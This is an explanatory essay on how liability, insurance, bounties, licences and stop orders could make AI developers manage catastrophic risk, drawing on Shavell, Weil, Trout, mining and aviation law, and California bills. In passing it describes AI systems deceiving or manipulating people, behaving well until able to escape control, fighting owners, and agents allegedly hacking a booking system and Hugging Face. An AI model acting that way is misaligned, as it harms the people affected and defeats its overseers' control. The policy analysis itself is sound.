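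Under negligence, the court also has to decide how much care was enough, and a firm that took that much care pays nothing. This can lead firms to do too much of a risky activity even if they do it carefully. With the first filter in place, the agent still causes $2 million of expected harm a year. If the agent earns $1.5 million a year after all other costs, a strictly liable developer would withdraw it, while one facing only negligence claims would keep selling it.

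Both rules depend on victims suing and winning. As with fines, damages would have to be higher to make up for the times when the firm pays nothing. Shavell cites estimates that the legal and other costs of lawsuits come to at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive.

### Choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) bases the choice between liability and regulation on whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued, and what each system costs to run.

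For AI, the case for liability weakens as the potential harm grows. Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts act only after an accident, while inspectors have to visit careful firms as well. If a chatbot's bad advice costs a customer $10,000, the developer can easily pay and the customer knows whom to sue. But if a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, the damages may exceed everything the developer owns, and investigators may never learn which model the attacker used. Shavell concludes that the law should directly constrain activities that seriously threaten health or the environment.

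The law can also combine safety requirements with liability for harm. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that neither is necessarily better than the other and that using both generally works best, because officials lack information and firms sometimes escape paying for the harm they cause. Officials can require the precautions they know to be worthwhile, and the threat of damages gives firms a reason to add others that officials haven't thought of.

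### A firm worth less than the harm

A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay in full for the harm it may cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident that does $100,000 of harm. That person has no more reason to avoid it than to avoid one that does $30,000 of harm, because they can't lose more than they have.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and a $3 billion precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would cut the expected harm from $10 billion to $5 billion, so its benefit to society would exceed its cost. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion. The precaution would cut its own expected loss only from $1 billion to $500 million, so it would decline to spend the $3 billion.

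Under strict liability, the precaution would pay for itself only if the developer were worth at least $600 billion. Under negligence, $300 billion would be enough, provided the court regards the precaution as part of reasonable care. A developer that took it would then owe nothing if the catastrophe happened anyway, so the precaution would remove all of its expected loss instead of half. Shavell shows that this is why the problem is generally less severe under negligence.

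Being judgment-proof also distorts which dangers a firm works on. Suppose the same developer, which can pay at most $100 billion, could either halve a 1% chance of an $80 billion accident or halve a 1% chance of a $1 trillion one. The first project would cut its expected liability by $400 million and the second by $500 million, so it would treat them as nearly equal, even though the second is worth more than twelve times as much to society.

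Some developers are worth much more than $100 billion. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars and could easily survive $20 billion in damages. But a company's market value can greatly overstate what victims would collect, because much of it depends on future profits that a catastrophe could wipe out. Staff can leave, and a discredited model may sell for little.

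One remedy Shavell discusses is requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. A minimum of $1 trillion would close almost every AI company, even those that could afford the $10 billion of expected harm. He also considers making parent companies or shareholders pay, requiring insurance, regulating safety directly, and sending people to prison. Recent proposals for AI mostly try to fix the problems with liability without resorting to direct regulation or prison.

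### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would make developers strictly liable and add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, when an accident could easily have been much worse. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects. The court would charge the company for those injuries and for the risk that such a deceptive system might have caused a catastrophe. The company would pay for that risk before any catastrophe happened, because afterward it could be bankrupt or there could be no courts left to make it pay.

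The method works only if there are enough near misses for each catastrophe. To charge the developer in the example for the whole $1 trillion, courts would have to add $1 billion to the damages for each near miss if there were 1,000 per catastrophe. If there were ten, they would have to add $100 billion, which is everything the developer has. If there were only two, they would have to add $500 billion and could not collect it. Weil acknowledges this limit and says that, if near misses prove rare, the government may need to approve models before release, as it does with medicines.

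For damages to reduce the risk of catastrophe, near misses must also share their causes with catastrophes. Weil points out that a more capable system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. A developer facing heavy damages for visible deception might train its models until that deception stopped. If a model had merely learned to wait, the training would appear to have worked and the developer would owe less, even though the model was just as dangerous.

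American courts would probably not award such sums today. Plaintiffs usually have to show malice or recklessness to win punitive damages, and courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of the actual harm, according to LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI. In 2003 the Supreme Court suggested that multiples of ten or more would rarely be constitutional. If a near miss caused $10 million of harm, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $90 million, less than a tenth of the $1 billion needed even in the most favourable case above. Legislatures could relax the malice requirement, but the constitutional limit would be harder to change.

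Courts would also have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been. The economist Robin Hanson offers a way around this in *Foom Liability*, with the formula

D = (M + H) × F^N

One formula for damages adds a fixed amount to the harm to victims, then multiplies the sum by a fixed factor once for each warning sign that contributed to the harm. Legislators would choose the amount and the factor. The eight possible signs include intentional deception, self-improvement, and an AI system fighting its owners for control. If the amount is $1 million, the factor is 3 and the harm is $2 million, the developer pays $3 million for an accident with no warning signs, $243 million for one with four, and about $20 billion for one with all eight. A court can count warning signs more easily than it can estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen. But the formula gives every sign the same weight,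 and nobody has evidence for choosing a factor of 3 instead of 2. A factor of 2 would cut the largest award to $768 million.

### Making competitors share the bill

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if one developer cannot fully pay for a catastrophe it causes, the others should pay the rest. Each would contribute according to its riskiness, which officials would estimate from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance companies. If one fails, its competitors help pay its customers' claims.

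Victims would receive more money. The effect on safety is less direct, because the developer that causes the catastrophe still loses at most what it owns. Friedman expects its competitors to press it to be careful, since they would now pay for its mistakes. Suppose four other developers, each also worth $100 billion, share the risk. If the first developer takes the $3 billion precaution, it saves $500 million, and the other four save $2 billion between them in expected payments. The total of $2.5 billion is less than the precaution costs. With six competitors, the total would be $3.5 billion, and the competitors could profitably help pay for the precaution.

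Developers would still have to agree on who paid what, and each would prefer to leave the cost to the others. They would also need to see inside a competitor's laboratory to know which precautions it lacked. Friedman suggests an exemption from antitrust law so that developers could agree on safety practices and audits. That might help, though officials would have to make sure the developers didn't also agree on prices.

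A developer may take more risks if others share the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make the others pay only after the responsible firm has spent everything it has. He also concedes that the scheme has no effect unless a court first holds somebody liable.

### Compulsory insurance

If the developer had to insure the full $1 trillion, a fair premium would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so the developer would spend the $3 billion on the precaution. But an insurer that can't tell whether the developer has taken the precaution will charge the same premium either way. The developer then gains nothing from being careful, not even the $500 million it would have saved without insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also concludes that compulsory cover tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to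 weaken care when they can't.

No insurer could sell a $1 trillion policy anyway. Trout estimates that even the largest companies cannot buy more than about $20 billion of cover in total, and that all American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion to absorb losses. If the developer bought $20 billion of cover, the precaution would cut its premium by $100 million, raising its total saving from $500 million to $600 million. A reply to Hanson, also called *Foom Liability*, suggests that the most ambitious labs should insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, but $100 billion is five times what Trout thinks the market can supply.

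Trout therefore argues for insurance mostly as a response to other problems. Developers may be too optimistic about their own models, hurry because their competitors do, or spend too little on safety research that everyone can copy. An insurer with its own money at risk has reason to correct these problems. It can refuse to cover a company that lacks a particular safeguard, as cyber insurers often do when customers don't use multi-factor authentication. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers to inspect power stations and adjusts each station's premium based on what they find.

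An insurance mandate would change little if it required many companies to buy about $100 million of general cover, because insurers would exclude the worst risks and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. A developer's liability policy may therefore cover a chatbot's mistakes but not an attack on the power grid.

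Trout would instead require a few leading developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes. The policies could not contain such exclusions or come from a subsidiary that insures only its parent. From conversations with insurers, he expects them to charge 6% to 10% of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover, and probably to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. He would encourage developers to set up a jointly owned insurer, as nuclear operators did, and have the government compel the insurance industry to form a pool if they failed to do so.

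Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would presumably benefit from more demand for AI insurance, though it did not fund his research. He acknowledges that the main difficulty is that nearly all the expertise needed to judge a frontier model is inside the AI companies. He also finds that insurers have priced the risk of nuclear accidents fairly well but were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. They may be similarly unprepared for some AI disasters.

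Weil and Trout disagree about whether the law should cap a developer's liability, as it does for American nuclear operators. Trout thinks a cap would lower premiums and do little harm if it were high enough, because beyond some point larger damages don't make firms more careful. Weil objects that a cap makes sense only if the main aim is to compensate victims. If a developer already couldn't pay the full damages it might owe, a cap above its total assets would change very little.

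### Bounties for reporting violations

Hanson's *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* also proposes a way to make violators much more likely to pay. The state would punish nearly all crimes with large fines, everyone would carry insurance to pay them, and private bounty hunters would find and prosecute offenders for a reward. *Fine-insured bounties as AI deterrent* applies this to AI, though its author calls the idea a "hare-brained scheme". In its hypothetical example, Arkansas fines anyone $1,000 for trying to advance AI and gives the money to whoever turned them in.

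These bounties apply to conduct, so they can work before an accident happens. Officials could use them to enforce a safety duty instead of a ban on research. Suppose 50 employees know that their company has skipped a required assessment, and each has a 0.5% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 22%. If a bounty raises each person's chance to 5%, that figure rises to 92%. If exposure always led to a $600 million fine, the bounty would raise the expected fine from about $130 million to about $550 million.

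Supporters of the idea acknowledge several weaknesses. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* lists collusion, false tips and chilling effects. For example, a company could have a friend report it and quietly return the reward, which would cancel out the fine if the two were equal. A $60 million reward for a $600 million fine would largely prevent that. But employees might still keep quiet about a problem until it became a violation they could be paid to report.

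Bounties do not add to a firm's assets, so they do not reduce the judgment-proof problem. Extinction Bounties' *What if someone cannot pay an extinction bounty they are guilty for?* proposes jail for offenders who cannot pay even after exhausting every other option. Insurance could also turn the fine into a routine expense. If the insurer pays the $600 million and the developer is allowed to leave the assessment undone, the developer avoids the requirement by paying only a premium.

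### Harms without a court or a culprit

Nobody can sue over human extinction, and a smaller catastrophe might still leave a country without working courts. Any payment for such a risk has to come beforehand, through damages for near misses or through premiums. Trout has suggested that the government could charge developers premiums for disasters too large for private insurers to cover, which would in effect be a tax on risk. Officials would have to estimate each model's risk, and this would be as hard for premiums as it is for offsets.

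Other harms have a victim but can't be traced to a particular company. Suppose an attacker uses three companies' models to plan a cyberattack and deletes the records. Each company can plausibly say that the crucial help came from another's model. California's courts faced a similar problem in 1980, when women harmed by a drug their mothers had taken could not tell which manufacturer had made it. The courts allowed the women to claim damages from manufacturers according to market share. But those manufacturers had all sold the same drug, whereas AI models differ in their safeguards. Dividing damages by market share would charge a careful developer as much as a careless one with the same share.

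Some harms are also too indirect for a lawsuit. Weil gives the example of a company that publishes details of an advanced model, helping competitors catch up. If the leading lab then rushes out a dangerous product, people harmed by that product could not realistically sue the company that published the details. He doubts that liability would do much about election interference either, because no particular person could bring the claim.

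### The law in late 2026

People harmed by AI in the United States mostly have to rely on general laws about negligence, defective products and consumer protection. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counted a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI in August 2026, including claims that ChatGPT contributed to deaths and mental distress. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Plaintiffs would then have to prove that a company was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring a model, and standards of reasonable care are still developing.

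The advantage of applying negligence to firms that cannot pay in full is limited, because negligence encourages precautions that a court will recognise, and Weil expects courts to ask mainly whether a developer followed established practice. A developer that ran the usual tests would probably owe nothing if someone misused its model for a huge fraud, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were weak. State safety laws may help plaintiffs indirectly, since a developer that broke its own published safety framework would find it harder to argue that it had been careful.

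Small harms may never reach a court. Axios describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The person who lost the place would be unlikely to hire a lawyer over one class, and before suing would have to work out whether to blame the user, the maker of the model or the company that supplied the agent.

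The European Union has had rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the new directive into national law. The directive treats software as a product. Victims have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but they don't have to prove that the maker was careless. A court may presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove.

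Under the directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand can be liable for injuries but not for money the agent loses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). JPMorgan, for instance, leaves customers to bear any losses its agent causes. Only individuals can claim, so a business shut down by a rogue model could not use these rules. Makers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries can remove this defence. A developer might well use it for a new and unexpected kind of AI failure.

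The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault in other cases, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the resulting gaps with Jahangir (2026) and argues for a new attempt. Later in October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that lawmakers were divided over bringing such rules back.

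### Adding to a safety duty or replacing it

Most American states require drivers to buy liability insurance, and drivers still have to obey the speed limit. Nuclear operators must follow detailed safety rules even though they carry insurance. Insurance doesn't excuse either group from the rules, and officials can act before an accident.

In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to rely more on liability in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom later vetoed. According to Weil, the company wanted to hold developers responsible for actual catastrophes and opposed enforcement before any harm. For catastrophic risks, damages would have replaced a duty that officials could enforce before the harm happened. Weil shares Anthropic's doubts about detailed safety rules, but objects that its plan could not deter a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for.

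Certification can replace either liability or regulation. Ball proposes private certificates, backed by yearly audits, that would shield developers from part of their liability for customers' misuse, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers would still have to meet any separate duty to assess their models. If a state also accepted the certificate as proof of assessment, the value of that duty would depend on whether the certifier had checked the same things and could stop a release. Certifiers would have some reason to be lenient, because they would compete for developers' business.

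Insurance might also replace regulation gradually, without any change in the law. Trout concedes that effective private supervision could discourage governments from developing their own expertise. If an insurer's engineers already inspect a laboratory, legislators may decide not to pay for public inspectors. If the insurer later leaves the market, nobody will be left to inspect the laboratory.

Insurance becomes a way to pay instead of complying if a developer can skip the required assessment and still release its model. Suppose an insurer charges 6% for a $2 billion policy if the developer completes the assessment and 10% if it doesn't. Skipping it adds $80 million to the premium. A developer that would gain $500 million by releasing its model two weeks early will pay that. If officials can block the release until the assessment is finished, the developer has to complete it whatever the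 insurer charges.

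## Bans and orders that money cannot lift

A company can buy its way past a ban if the only penalty for ignoring it is a fine. The EU AI Act prohibits some uses of AI outright, such as inferring employees' emotions at work or scraping photos indiscriminately from the internet to build face recognition databases. The maximum fine for breaking these bans is 7% of worldwide turnover, the highest in the act. Suppose a company with €1 billion in turnover earns €250 million a year in profit by selling access to a scraped database. Even if it pays the maximum of €70 million every year, it keeps €180 million. A start-up also risks little, because the ceiling for small and medium-sized companies is 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is lower. If its turnover is €10 million, the most it can be fined is €700,000.

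The American company Clearview AI built such a database before the AI Act existed. Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands fined it more than €90 million. Clearview replied that European law did not apply to it, and it stayed in business. The Dutch authority then said it would look into whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable.

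The AI Act also lets national authorities order a banned system off the market. Such an order would cost the company with the scraped database its entire €250 million profit instead of €70 million, and the company could not pay to put the product back on sale.

### Licences, orders and prison

A licensing requirement makes the developer act first. It has to show officials a finished assessment before it releases a model, and if they do nothing, the model stays unreleased. Under a rule enforced by fines, the developer can release the model with the assessment unfinished, and officials then have to find out, investigate and sue. Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* proposes licences based on a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough. For the most capable systems, companies would need quantitative guarantees of safety before they could begin development.

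A proposed California ballot initiative comes close to creating bans and orders that money cannot lift. *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (Attorney General of California, 2026) describes a seven-member commission that companies would have to notify before expanding what their systems can do. The commission could delay some expansions and revoke a company's annual certification, according to *All Initiatives* (Legislative Analyst's Office).

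Officials can also suspend an existing licence. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant did not restart for two years.

Where no licence is needed, officials may be able to issue a stop order, which halts an activity or product until the company meets a requirement. For products, this can mean a withdrawal, which ends further supply, or a recall, which also retrieves what customers already have. In other cases, officials must ask a court for an injunction. A company that disobeys an injunction is in contempt of court, and the judge can impose a fine that grows every day until it obeys, or jail the people responsible.

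A regulator can also take away what the company gained. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete face recognition models it had trained on users' photos, but did not fine it. A frontier developer that had to delete a model that cost $1 billion to train would lose far more than it would from any fine under California's law. Deletion works only if officials can find every copy, and it does not erase what the company's engineers learned from building the model.

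Personal liability changes an executive's decision about whether to comply, because a company can often reimburse a fine but cannot serve a prison sentence on the executive's behalf. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. The president, who was fined only $250, had not caused the problem, but he had the authority to prevent it.

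Officials can undermine most of these tools by accepting money to drop them. If a state sues for an injunction and then settles for money, the company has paid to avoid the injunction. American mining and aviation laws largely prevent this by tying the end of an order to the condition of the mine or aircraft.

### Ordering miners out

Federal inspectors examine every underground mine in the United States at least four times a year. The Mine Act of 1977 gives them stronger powers as an operator's conduct gets worse.

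| What the inspector finds | What the inspector does | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| A violation | Issues a citation with a deadline for fixing it | The operator fixes it |
| A violation still unfixed after the deadline | Orders miners out of the affected area | An inspector confirms the repair |
| Two violations within 90 days that the operator inexcusably failed to prevent, the first of them serious | Orders miners out, and does so again for each similar violation | An inspection that finds no similar violations |
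| A serious violation at a mine with a pattern of them | Orders miners out, and does so again for each serious violation | An inspection of the whole mine that finds no serious violations |
| An imminent danger, with or without a violation | Orders miners out immediately | The danger has gone |

An order may cover a single tunnel or the whole mine, and the people needed to make repairs can stay. The operator owes a fine for any violation, but paying it does not let the other miners return. The operator must also pay many of the idled miners, in some cases for up to a week. If the operator disobeys the order, the government can seek an injunction, and anyone who wilfully ignores an order can go to prison.

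Inspectors use the narrower powers often. In special inspections of troubled mines between 2010 and 2014, they issued about 1,200 orders and about 13,000 citations. But a Labor Department audit found in 2010 that in 32 years the mine safety agency had never successfully used its power over mines with a pattern of violations, partly because operators could delay the process by contesting citations. The agency first placed mines in the pattern-of-violations category in 2011, and it made the process harder to delay in 2013. By its own count, the number of mines with the worst records fell from about 50 in 2010 to about a dozen in 2014.

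The death rate among American coal miners fell from about 6 in 10,000 in 1977 to about 1 in 10,000 in 2016. Nobody can say how much of this came from withdrawal orders, because mines also became more mechanised and more coal came from surface mines, which are safer.

The evidence about publicity is better. Since 2010, mining companies listed on the stock market have had to tell investors within four business days of receiving an imminent danger order from an inspector. They have also had to include their safety records in financial reports, although the government was already publishing those records elsewhere. In 2017 the accounting researcher Hans Christensen and colleagues found that citations and injuries at these companies' mines then fell by more than a tenth compared with mines whose owners were not listed.

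A company can still treat a short order as a tolerable business expense. Inspectors issued 48 withdrawal orders in 2009 at Upper Big Branch, the Massey mine that exploded the following year. Each order made the company fix a particular hazard, and production then resumed until inspectors found the next one. Such orders enforce individual duties much better than fines do, but they do not necessarily change how a company manages safety.

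### Grounding aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner's design, the factory that builds it, each aircraft and the airline that flies it. If the agency later finds an unsafe condition, it issues an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to make specific inspections or repairs by a deadline. It issues hundreds of these a year, and most let the aircraft keep flying until the deadline. In an emergency, it can ground an aircraft type immediately.

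The FAA has rarely grounded a whole type of airliner, but it grounded the DC-10 in 1979, the Boeing 787 in 2013, the 737 MAX in 2019 and the MD-11 in 2025. A 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 because flight control software repeatedly pushed its nose down. The FAA warned pilots and gave Boeing time to rewrite the software, although its own analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, bringing the death toll to 346. China grounded the aircraft the next day and European regulators the day after that, but the FAA waited until 13 March.

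The FAA kept American airlines from flying the MAX for 20 months, until it had approved new software, maintenance work and pilot training. The grounding and its consequences cost Boeing more than $20 billion. Boeing agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million for misleading the FAA, a little over 1% of that amount. A manufacturer that could treat the penalty as a business expense would still have good reason to fear having its aircraft grounded.

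Grounding an aircraft also prevents a crash when the company has miscalculated or cannot pay, because, unlike a fine, it does not depend on changing managers' decisions. Stop orders are therefore useful against judgment-proof firms, which lack the assets to pay what they would owe.

After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft for inspection and capped MAX production at 38 a month. Boeing could not pay to exceed the cap. The FAA raised it to 42 in October 2025, after reviewing Boeing's quality controls.

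### The European Commission's powers

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can first demand documents and evaluate the model. It may open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission makes binding. These enforcement powers began to apply in August 2026.

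Under the act, a developer that ignores a recall faces another fine, capped at 3% of its worldwide turnover, the same ceiling that applies to ordinary breaches. A developer that earned more than that by keeping a model on sale in Europe could in theory pay the fine instead of obeying even a recall.

The Commission has stronger powers over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. It can act as a market surveillance authority, and EU product law lets such authorities require internet companies to restrict access to a website if nothing else would end a serious risk. An order is harder to ignore if other companies help to carry it out. Similarly, airlines kept the MAX grounded partly because insurers and foreign regulators would not have accepted anything else.

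### Injunctions and proposals in Washington

SB 53's penalty clause authorizes only monetary penalties. However, California's unfair competition law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop unlawful business practices, so he could probably seek an injunction against a developer that kept violating SB 53. New York's attorney general has a similar power over businesses that repeatedly break the law. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that provision.

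In November 2026 Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. According to White, the state claims that the company failed to secure and monitor models during testing, and that this led its AI agents to hack the AI platform Hugging Face. If the state wins, the court may have to consider whether to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, as well as how much the company should pay.

Anthropic has been lobbying for a federal law that would let the government block a model's release. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, citing *Politico*, reports that officials could do so only if the model risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the lab and its models. The lab could pay them, as long as the payment did not affect their independence. The proposal goes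 further than Anthropic's position in 2024, when it opposed enforcement before any harm had occurred.

If a developer skipped its assessment, officials might lack the best evidence that the model was dangerous, which the threshold would require them to show. Mine inspectors can order miners out because of an imminent danger, even if the operator has broken no rule. They have a separate power to order miners out when the operator has missed a deadline for fixing a violation, without having to show that anyone is about to be hurt. A law on AI could likewise let officials block a release simply because the assessment was missing.

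The FRONTIER Act, with its emergency suspensions, is one of several federal proposals. Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, describes talks about making companies responsible for designing safe products, with a role for federal courts. The draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

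### The California bills of December 2026

In September 2026 Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules, including a "kill switch" of the kind he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The report that followed in November recommended letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, which *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. On 7 December legislators introduced several bills that would put much of this into law.

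AB 1 would let the state's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders. The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says officials could use these orders to contain a serious incident or to make a company disclose information about one. Containing an incident could presumably mean shutting down the model. Officials can do this only if they learn of the incident in time, and the bill would give developers one hour to report one that puts lives at imminent risk. It would also require developers to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. Officials can't recall a model that was never released, so this assessment could catch dangers that a power over products would miss.

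SB 27 would regulate the pace of AI development. It would cap the compute that large developers use to build more capable systems, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. The emergency services office could also set compute limits, delay or restrict the internal use of models that automate AI research, and require developers to devote a minimum share of compute to reducing risk. Developers would have to publish monthly reports, which independent evaluators would check. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving labs and that officials would adjust the caps quarterly.

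These caps are more like the FAA's limit on Boeing's production than like cap and trade, because a lab could not buy another lab's unused share. The caps limit a share of a lab's compute, so the amount allowed grows with the lab's total. A lab that may use 30% of its compute to develop stronger models can use 30 units if it has 100, and 60 if it has 200. To keep the lab at 30 units after that growth, officials would have to halve the cap to 15%, which may be why the bill's supporters want quarterly adjustments. Mowshowitz, who endorses the bill, notes that an OpenAI employee who writes as "Roon" likes AB 1 but worries about using shares of compute as a measure.

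Officials would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before using SB 27's powers. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) describes the trigger as progress fast enough to threaten security or developers' ability to control their systems. These conditions would protect companies from arbitrary limits but also slow officials down, so AB 1's emergency orders would be more useful during an incident.

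Mowshowitz describes another bill, SB 11, as an outright moratorium. It appears to be Senator Jerry McNerney's proposal for a temporary pause on recursive self-improvement. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) says the package containing the pause would also ensure emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI. A moratorium leaves officials less to decide than SB 27 does because they do not have to choose a percentage, but they would still have to say what counts as self-improvement when a lab's engineers already use AI to write much of their code.

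Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) reports that other bills introduced that day include criminal penalties for developers whose systems escape human control. Newsom and his successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, have expressed support for new measures. But none of these bills is law yet, and legislators could change any of them. If the final versions punish violations only with a modest fine, a lab could pay to exceed a compute cap.

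### Mistaken and costly shutdowns

Officials can refund a mistaken fine, but they cannot give a company back the weeks it lost to a mistaken shutdown. If stopping a model costs its developer $250 million a week, a four-week suspension costs $1 billion. If the suspension would prevent a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm, it is worthwhile when the chance of that catastrophe is above 0.1%. If the harm would be only $2 billion, the chance has to be above 50%. Shutdowns are therefore easiest to justify for the gravest dangers, but officials also find the probability of those dangers hardest to estimate.

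An order to shut down a model can hurt its users as well as its developer. A hospital or software company that relies on the model might have to stop work at an hour's notice. Licences can cause a less visible loss by keeping useful products from ever reaching the public. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that stricter American drug approval had cut the number of new drugs by more than half without noticeably improving their quality. Other researchers dispute how much of the fall the law caused, and his estimate doesn't account for the rare disasters that approval prevents, such as the thousands of birth defects that thalidomide caused in countries that had allowed it.

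A fast appeal limits the damage from a mistaken order. If the FAA suspends an airline's certificate in an emergency, the airline has two days to ask the National Transportation Safety Board to review whether there is an emergency, and the board must answer within five days. The suspension stays in force in the meantime. An AI company could have the same right, although the reviewers would need technical staff who could understand the model as quickly as aviation experts understand an aircraft.

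Officials can also keep an order narrow, as mine inspectors do when they close one tunnel. They could make a developer turn off a model's ability to run code, stop new customers from signing up, or move everyone back to an earlier model. A hospital that uses the model would lose some performance but could keep working. Developers would need to build and test these options in advance, which is a good reason to require shutdown plans before an emergency.

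### Developers in other countries

An order from California or Brussels may move the danger elsewhere. *Keep the Future Human*, which favours strict limits, concedes that a company can generally avoid a local ban by moving. If a compute cap slows five American labs but not a foreign one, the foreign lab may catch up and release an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards.

This objection is much stronger against general caps than against orders about a particular model. If a developer has lost control of an AI agent, stopping that agent reduces the danger immediately, whatever companies abroad are doing. A two-week delay to finish an assessment would rarely decide which country leads in AI, but a cap lasting years could. Supporters of such a cap therefore need either agreement with other governments or a lead large enough to give up some of it for safety.

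Officials can enforce some limits through hardware. *Keep the Future Human* suggests chips that stop after a set amount of computing unless their permission is renewed, so a regulator could turn off a model by refusing to renew it. Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so a handful of governments could require this feature worldwide. The requirement would also give those governments enormous power over everyone who uses the chips.

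Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), no order can recall the model, because anyone may have downloaded a copy and deleting the original does not remove those copies. Officials can therefore act only before release, which makes the case for a licence stronger for these models than for those that run only on the developer's servers.

### Powers that regulators are afraid to use

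The mine safety agency's unused power and the FAA's hesitation after the Indonesian crash also suggest that officials are more reluctant to issue an order the more damage it does, and that companies notice this. Suppose the only alternative to a small fine is a shutdown that would cost a developer $5 billion, and the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that officials will order it. The expected cost is $50 million. If officials can instead suspend the model for one week, at a cost of $250 million, and the developer thinks there is a 40% chance that they will, the expected cost is $100 million. The milder penalty deters twice as much because officials are more likely to use it.

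In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommend that regulators start with persuasion and warnings, then move to fines, and suspend or revoke a licence only if the company keeps refusing to comply. They argue that the severe penalties make the mild ones more effective, because a company that ignores a warning knows what could follow. For AI, officials might give a developer a deadline for a missing assessment, then block new customers, then suspend the model. Officials would need the power to skip steps in an emergency, since a company might otherwise count on several warnings before facing a penalty.

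Some evidence suggests that escalation works. In 2020 the economists Wesley Blundell, Gautam Gowrisankaran and Ashley Langer studied the EPA's enforcement of air pollution rules, which imposes heavier fines and closer scrutiny on repeat offenders. They estimated that pollution damage would be 164% higher if the agency punished each violation the same way regardless of a plant's history, while keeping total fines unchanged. This estimate comes from a model of how plants decide to invest, and it concerns fines and inspections more than shutdowns. Escalation also requires repeat offences, so it might come too late if an AI developer's first serious violation caused a catastrophe.

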